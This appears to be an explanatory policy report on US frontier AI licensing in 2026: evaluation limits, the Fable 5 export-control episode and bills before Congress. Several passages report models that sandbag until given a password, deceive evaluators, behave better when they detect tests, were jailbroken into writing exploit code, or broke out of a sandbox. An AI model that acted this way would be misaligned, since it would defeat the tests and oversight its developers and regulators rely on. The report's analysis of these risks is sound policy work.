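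An AI developer could show the agency one model and release another, or quietly use an unapproved model inside the company. Salvador considers this another deep problem and recommends protecting and rewarding employees who report it. He also cites a more hopeful argument from Carpenter and Ezell that drug companies want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next product, because they earn most from their newest ones. They argue that AI developers have the same incentive, perhaps a stronger one, since a newer model overtakes theirs within a year or so. Boeing had less to lose from damaging its relationship with its regulator because it brings out new types of aircraft much less often.

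A model may also behave differently during tests even if no one at the company wants it to. Salvador cites experiments in which researchers trained a capable model to act like a weak one until it received a password, and others in which chatbots deliberately deceived evaluators. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) later tested whether ordinary frontier models can tell evaluations from real use, on 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

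A model's ability to recognise a test matters because it can change how the model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding a mistake from the user, when they believed they were being tested. Safety training cut the rate of such actions in the o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the drop came from the model's awareness of being tested. An agency that saw only the 0.4% figure might have approved the model on the basis of behaviour that might not continue outside tests.

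Unlike ordinary inaccuracy, this kind of error remains however many times the test is repeated. Private tests help only if the model cannot recognise them as tests. Officials can make them look more like everyday work, examine the model's internal workings, and compare its behaviour in the tests with records of real use. Those records are available only once some people are using the model, which is another argument for releasing it in stages. Measurements of what a model can do are somewhat more reliable than measurements of how it tends to behave, because testers can retrain a model that seems to be underperforming and see whether its scores rise sharply.

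Outsiders sometimes find flaws that safety evaluators missed. Sexton reports that in June 2026 another company discovered a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the US government ordered restrictions that suspended access to the model worldwide. The officials who received the warning had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. One case is weak evidence of how often evaluations fail, and Sexton notes that the order was not based on a finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. But the case fits his description of a safety decision as "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

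Testing can also be dangerous. Salvador proposes running risky experiments in sandboxes, which are computer systems closed off from the outside world. After the breakout of July 2026, an agency would have to inspect the sandbox before relying on any test run inside it.

### Models that never reach the agency

Judging applications also depends on developers submitting them. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that malicious developers would ignore the rules. Regulators could watch the data centres, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, so they would have to watch more and more of them. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, took 384 chips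 and 60 days. At the lowest rental price that Kapoor and Narayanan quote, $1.44 an hour per chip, that comes to about $800,000. They concluded that a licensing system would bring a few years' delay at most.

Salvador thinks that officials could easily detect unlicensed training, because only a few data centres can handle a run above his threshold. The two positions are compatible because each year's most powerful models need enormous facilities that are hard to hide, while the previous year's abilities get cheaper and easier to reproduce in secret. Licensing could therefore give hospitals and software companies time to repair their systems before an ability becomes common, though the benefit depends on whether they use that time.

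Kapoor and Narayanan also objected to who would do the judging. They thought a varied group of academics, companies and charities would find more of the risks than a few licensed firms working in private. A licensing agency could meet part of this objection by inviting such people to test each model before deciding on a licence. It could not easily let them study the model freely for as long as they want, which is what they would most like.

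### Two kinds of mistake

Any test that is less than perfect will lead the agency to approve some dangerous models and refuse some safe ones. Salvador asks for tests that are good at avoiding both mistakes but does not say how good. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that 1 model in 20 is dangerous, and that the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. Out of 200 applications, the results would be:

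| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Approved | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

About a third of the refused models (9 of 28) and about 0.6% of the approved ones (1 of 172) are dangerous. Opponents of licensing could correctly point out that about two in three refusals are mistakes, and supporters could correctly reply that the agency has cut the share of dangerous models on the market from 5% to 0.6%. Most refusals are mistakes because safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate among them leads to more refusals than the dangerous models do. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, about eleven in twelve refusals based on the same tests would be mistakes.

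Suppose the agency set a stricter standard that caught all ten dangerous models but failed 30% of the safe ones, or 57 instead of 19. It would stop one more dangerous model but hold back 38 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 38 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. An engineered epidemic would almost certainly do that much harm, but a wave of online fraud may well not. This is another reason to keep the list of requirements short, since a requirement aimed at a modest harm can cause as many wrongful refusals as one aimed at a catastrophe.

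Now suppose that some dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well, so the agency catches only half of them. Five dangerous models get through instead of one, and the share of approved models that are dangerous rises from 0.6% to 2.8%. Officials might not notice, because the drop in refusals from 28 to 24 could just as easily mean that developers were getting better at safety.

Letting developers reapply also weakens the tests. A developer whose model fails will usually adjust it and apply again. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each time and the adjustments don't make it safer, it has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. An agency can limit this risk by using new tests each time and asking what the developer changed.

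Officials tend to hear more about approving a harmful product than about rejecting a good one. When an approved product kills people, there are hearings and headlines. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, became well known for turning down thalidomide in the early 1960s, but few people can name a regulator who kept a good product off the market. In June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had been using for years, and nobody can say which Americans would have avoided skin cancer if it had been approved sooner. An AI licensing agency would feel the same pressure to refuse too often, though companies, and politicians worried about China, might also press it to approve.

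A wrongful refusal does much less harm if the developer gets clear reasons and a new decision within weeks, so the agency can then be strict. Sexton's time limits would help, as would his proposal to let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first. Hospitals could then use Heron to look for their own weak points while officials decided whether to allow everyone else to use it.

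Castro would avoid wrongful refusals by letting developers decide whether to release their models. He wants Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, so that it can evaluate frontier models in cooperation with the companies. In the example, CAISI's tests would raise the same 28 alarms. The 19 safe models could launch on time if their developers were confident that the alarms were false. The developers of the nine dangerous models would also decide whether to release them, having already spent heavily on them and with competitors close behind. Castro notes that most major developers already take part in testing voluntarily, but Sexton objects that they can stop whenever they like.

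## How did the US government come to approve releases without a licensing law?

In early 2026, AI companies could decide whether to let the government test a model and when to release it. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each withheld a leading model from the public until officials agreed to its release, although Congress had passed no licensing law. The change began with a model that was unusually good at hacking.

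### Mythos and the postponed order

Anthropic announced the model, called Mythos, in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early version found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations, for defensive use, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its speed was part of the worry, because in tests that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A hospital that took a week to install the fix would be exposed for nearly all of that week.

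The White House had been considering pre-release reviews of models since at least the spring, and an early draft of an executive order would have made them mandatory. According to the Miami Herald, Politico reported in May that companies might need a government "green light". Anonymous officials told Politico that the president's advisers were split into three camps, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, favoured innovation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted companies to offer an early look at new models voluntarily, and their view largely prevailed. People at the companies told Axios that the companies cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New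 frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

The White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May, but Trump abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). He worried that the order could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, and he approved a revised text on the night of 1 June, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The main change shortened the time the government could have a model before other outsiders got it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry had asked for 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

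### The order of 2 June

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified test of how well a model can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Most of the bills since 2023 select models by training compute, but this order uses a single dangerous ability. A model that could help someone make a virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

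The other was a voluntary framework for early access. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. In the framework's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often described the period as 30 days before public release.

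If Heron's developer had finished its model that summer, it could not have run the classified test itself. It would have had to ask whether Heron was covered, as Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. He argues that early access also gives developers a commercial reason to take part, because the government helps to choose the first customers, and those may be banks and power companies that every developer wants. Reddy also considers whether the framework might have become irrelevant, since nothing in it forces a developer to come forward, but he thinks events later in June made this unlikely.

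Section 3 of the order, which sets up the framework, ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and the Commerce Department had powers over exports under other laws, which it used ten days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction of the order, though it went against the order's spirit and not its wording.

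### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it until further notice to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access to it, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges.

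Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how such an order works. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, notifying it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's order would therefore have covered both a customer in Toronto and a French engineer at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed to use them.

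The Commerce Department had never before applied export controls to an AI model in this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries might use the models. He gave Anthropic no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, meaning a way round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

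Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company stood to benefit from this result, but a regulator would need the same comparison. There is little sign that officials made one before they acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

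### How the models came back

Sacks soon wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible", as InfoQ (2026) reported. In a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), some members of Congress asked the department which laws it was relying on and what facts supported its finding of a military risk.

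On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 if the user was on a list of approved organisations. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because officials could name everyone who would use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

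Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and offered staff and computing power for testing them. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

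Sexton complained in August that the administration had not explained its decision or what had made the model safe. Anthropic has explained part of this, and says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to tell what standard Fable 5 failed on 12 June, or what standard it met on 30 June.

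### A request to OpenAI

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. In a statement that Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI described the preview as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

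The request had no legal force, and OpenAI could have refused it. But Fable 5 was still offline, and the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it raised concerns about its models being used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may have had other motives, since it already restricted its best hacking tools to vetted users. Still, it announced the delay as "bad news", so it presumably would not have chosen to delay on its own.

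Officials have to carry out the threat against one company, but after that a polite request may be enough to control releases. A request also gives companies less to contest, because there is no order for a court to strike down.

Both companies disliked being handled case by case and pressed the administration to write down a process for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

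### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, about when the order's 60 days ran out, but did not publish it. It was still secret on 9 September, when 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump asking for its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published their letter as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The organisations accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted to know the standards and how the process worked. They wrote that the framework carried "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". Without the text, outsiders cannot check that claim or tell whether officials treat the 30 days as a limit.

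On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI signed a two-page accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that these controls worked, and a committee of independent board members would oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties and does not require companies to ask anyone's permission before a release, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

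In October the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. It is named after the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that delay in reporting incidents would "not be tolerated". Clayton may also let the industry set up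 a body to regulate itself, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

The task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to have its board committee hold a first compliance review. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises were still voluntary in early December and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

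### Does the word "licensing" fit?

Several critics say the US government already licenses releases in practice. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step created one. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result of the two June interventions "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, wrote that a standing government veto over releases was "already the status quo". The administration describes its policy as voluntary cooperation and its one binding order as an export control.

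The table compares the two interventions with an ordinary licence.

| Feature of a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to wait | Yes, before serving foreign users | No |
| Decision before release | No, three days after it | Yes, before the broad launch |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None |
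| Reasons | A risk of foreign military use, without details | Altman mentioned only the government's request |
| Appeal | A customer sued on 23 June | No order to appeal against |

Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign users until officials agreed, just as under a licence. But the order came after the launch, so it also resembled an emergency order. OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch, though no law required it to.

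A government can run a licensing system without published criteria, deadlines, stated reasons or a clear route of appeal, because applicants still need its permission. These features protect applicants from arbitrary decisions, so their absence in the US is a reason to call its system a bad one.

No developer has a general duty to apply, which is a stronger reason to doubt the label. Two interventions in one summer are weak evidence of a permanent system, and the accord and its deadlines concern audits and internal controls. Supporters of the label can reply that the August framework is secret, so the largest companies could be seeking approval for every major release without public knowledge. The early access that Anthropic promised in June would make that easier.

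On the public evidence, "veto" seems more accurate than "licence", because officials showed that they could stop a release when they wanted to, but a developer they had not noticed could launch without asking. The difference may be small for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have so much to lose that they will probably ask first, but it is much larger for a small developer that has never dealt with the White House. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The Act would also go further, because developers of advanced models would need approval whether or not officials had taken an interest in them.

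## What would the bills before Congress require?

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier models, and only the MONITOR Act would require a licence to release a model. The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring approval for every release. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to Hashim and colleagues, and would leave stronger state laws in force. The table also includes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which differs from Trahan's revision on several points.

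| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to release a model? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who evaluates | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | Private verifiers |
| How officials can stop a model | By withholding approval | By blocking its release, or by an emergency order | By an emergency order | By blocking it if it is dangerous |
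| Stronger state laws | Stay | Stay | Give way in three areas | Stay |
| Sponsors | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican | Three Democrats and three Republicans | A Democrat |
| Stage in early December | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December | In committee since 23 July | Put forward without its Republican co-author |

### The MONITOR Act

In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff presented the bill as part of a "major AI safety package" and said it would bring oversight to the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Under the bill, independent verification organisations would evaluate a model, and the government would decide whether the developer may release it.

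Under this arrangement, Heron's developer would bring in a verifier in the spring and send the results to the regulator. If the regulator had not decided by 1 June, the developer would have to keep Heron inside the company, even if the verifier's report was good.

Salvador's design has the developer run the tests while agency staff watch and repeat some of them. Under the MONITOR Act, a verifier would run the tests instead of the developer, and the agency could start work without hundreds of expert testers of its own. But officials would be judging the verifier's report on a model they had not tested themselves. If the verifier never gave Heron the tools to attack a hospital, the regulator would have to notice that the test was missing, and for that it would need at least a few people as skilled as the verifier's.

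Schiff (2026) gave his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake, and he pointed to developers who had lost control of AI agents. He also praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" within AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and wanted a law requiring every company to accept the monitors.

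A licence to release would only partly address that worry, because it would not cover agents that break out during testing. Monitors inside the company could catch these breakouts if they had access to models still in development. This seems to be the main reason to want both a licence and monitors. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, even though it does not require a licence. The Act would also cover internal deployment.

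A statute could fix much of what was wrong with the June interventions, which had no deadlines and no published criteria. The MONITOR Act might do so, depending on how soon the regulator must answer, what a developer would pay for releasing a model without approval, and how the developer could appeal a refusal. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not give these details. Under general administrative law, a federal court can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but this protects AI developers only weakly because a model could be out of date before the court ruled.

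Castro's argument from May was about pre-approval itself, so opponents can use it more directly against this bill than against the other two. People who favour strict rules may object instead that a licence is only as demanding as the standards behind it, and that a regulator that approved whatever the verifiers passed would give weak models an official endorsement. The bill had no Republican sponsor when Schiff introduced it.

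### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their proposal on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

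This comes close to a licence, but it differs when officials do nothing. Suppose the evaluators finish testing Heron on 12 June and report something worrying, but the secretary has not acted by 20 June. Heron would have to wait under the MONITOR Act. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the company could apparently go ahead, at the risk of penalties if Heron turned out to breach the standards. To stop a model under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary has to decide to block it and presumably has to defend that decision.

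*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, gives the sponsors' reasons. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said, less than two months after Trump had said that AI companies should police themselves. She described civil penalties for violations and an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, the Republican, was milder, saying she wanted companies to show they had done the necessary work before their systems went into wide use, and to leave room for her state, Utah, to set safeguards. Beyer said the three were still asking experts for comments on the text.

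Two parts of the draft go beyond an ordinary release licence. One makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If Heron escaped a test and hacked into a hospital on its own, the hospital could sue, and the company could not argue in its defence that nobody had told Heron to do it. This provision probably would not cover an attack directed by criminals, since the model would have done what its user intended.

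The other part concerns the speed of AI development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, presumably including computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. For anyone who thinks the danger lies in that research, this power matters more than the power to block a release. It would also be much harder to use, because someone has to decide how to measure growth in capabilities, and a company's researchers may not know how much better the next model will be until they have trained it.

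Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as the draft's biggest problem. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, most developers' duties would have begun in July 2028. By comparison, Anthropic took about two months in 2026 to go from Mythos to Mythos 5.

The delay would also give the Commerce Department a new power to halt models during those 18 months, before most of what is meant to guide it, including the standards and the evaluators, was in place. The situation would resemble June 2026, but with a firmer legal basis. The sponsors could shorten the gap by starting with one or two standards that testers already know how to check, such as limits on hacking ability.

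### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were promoting the draft on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his executive order. It ran to 269 pages and also dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The frontier part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covered transparency, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers.

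Obernolte had long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and Trahan wanted more oversight of developers. The draft gave him three years of preemption in exchange for published safety frameworks and outside verification. The draft drew objections from both parties. DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, planned to study how the draft would affect free expression.

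LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, said that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The July bill moved toward both. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, Obernolte and Trahan kept the core of the draft and dropped the sections on other subjects. They limited preemption to three functions, added an emergency power, and cut the time for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

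The July text also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum had noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not count a model's deception of its own developer. The July text counts it if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The definition also covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. Officials would therefore probably have learned of a breakout like the one in July within three days, whether or not the developer ever meant to release the model.

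The July bill would sort developers by size and impose more requirements on the larger ones. The figures in the U.S. House of Representatives bill text cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
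| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verifier |

An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while a verifier assesses whether the framework and how the company is run are good enough. If Heron's developer had earned $300 million and spent $2 billion, it would have had an auditor but no verifier. It could have passed the audit without an outsider checking whether its framework covered hospitals, though the commerce department would set minimum requirements for all frameworks.

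The Office of Rep. Trahan gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. A company that barely qualified as very large would take in about $4.6 million a day, so one continuing violation could cost it more than a fifth of its revenue. The same penalty might have little effect on a company with revenues of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The attorney general could sue for the penalty, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

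Most of this would have started within a year. The bill gave the department 180 days to write rules on frameworks and verifiers, after publishing drafts and considering public comments. Large developers would have had a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, or 90 days from the date they qualified as large, if that was later.

Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, preferred "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" to a patchwork of fifty state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Obernolte and Trahan both sit, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

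Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. It would create the new regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers may welcome the lack of standards at first, but without them a company cannot tell in advance what would lead officials to block a model. Anthropic made this complaint in June. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

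### How the private verifiers would work

Both the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act depend on independent verification organisations, and the July bill sets out how these would operate. An organisation that wants to be a verifier would apply to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. Its application would include a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would get a developer to correct a fault, how it would keep up with the technology, and who would do the work. The under secretary could license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular dangers. Rules on funding and conflicts of interest would also apply.

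According to a Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the Obernolte-Trahan legislation would have verifiers monitor risk continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This is almost the reverse of a licence, because government lawyers would have to persuade a judge, probably in a hurry, that the model was dangerous, and the developer could launch if they failed.

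According to the op-ed, the bill's supporters wanted private verifiers, rather than more money for CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". Several organisations trying different methods may well find good ones sooner than a single agency. But the lack of tests also makes it awkward to license verifiers, because the under secretary would have to decide, within months of taking office, that every element of a plan was adequate when nobody yet knew which tests worked. The bill allows for mistakes by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence once new technology has made its methods obsolete.

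Verifiers would have to apply the July bill's unusual standard, under which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose that Heron would bring benefits worth $5 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling attacks that cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so Heron passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and Heron fails. No one has a reliable way to tell these two probabilities apart for an AI model.

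The standard at least answers the question Salvador left open of how to weigh a benefit such as a cure against a risk such as a cyberattack. It works much as it does for medicines, but it is unclear whether that approach is right for catastrophes. The developer and its customers get most of the benefit, while the people harmed by an attack on hospitals may never have used the model.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk addresses one problem that Guha and colleagues raised, that of chatbots repeating what is already on Wikipedia. It excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, a broad category of general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic's finding that other models could write the same exploit code as Fable 5 would not have helped it under this exception.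 The rule is sensible because without it, one careless release would lower the standard for every developer. But a verifier might also object to a model whose release would barely change what criminals can do.

A verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short. It can keep the licence by showing that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report every fault they find, and probably many that don't matter. Officials could end up with long reports in which serious warnings are hard to find. That would be a bigger problem under the MONITOR Act, where the regulator has to approve or refuse each model on the basis of such work, than under the FRONTIER Act, where officials need to read closely only when something looks badly wrong. The opposite risk, that verifiers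 are too lenient with the companies that pay them, depends mainly on how the rules arrange their funding.

### What stalled in the Senate

For a few days in September, the Senate looked likely to move first. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The draft would have imposed a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking such steps.

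The negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would not have needed a licence, but the demand for proof would still have moved part of the burden onto them. Officials would have learned that Heron's maker had done nothing about hospitals, but only if they had thought to ask.

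Stan reports that the draft would have overridden state AI laws, which was a main objection from critics. In their letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, urged senators not to give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. They also insisted that the government, not the companies, write the standards, which a duty merely to be reasonable would not guarantee. By December, Hashim and colleagues did not count the draft among the serious proposals.

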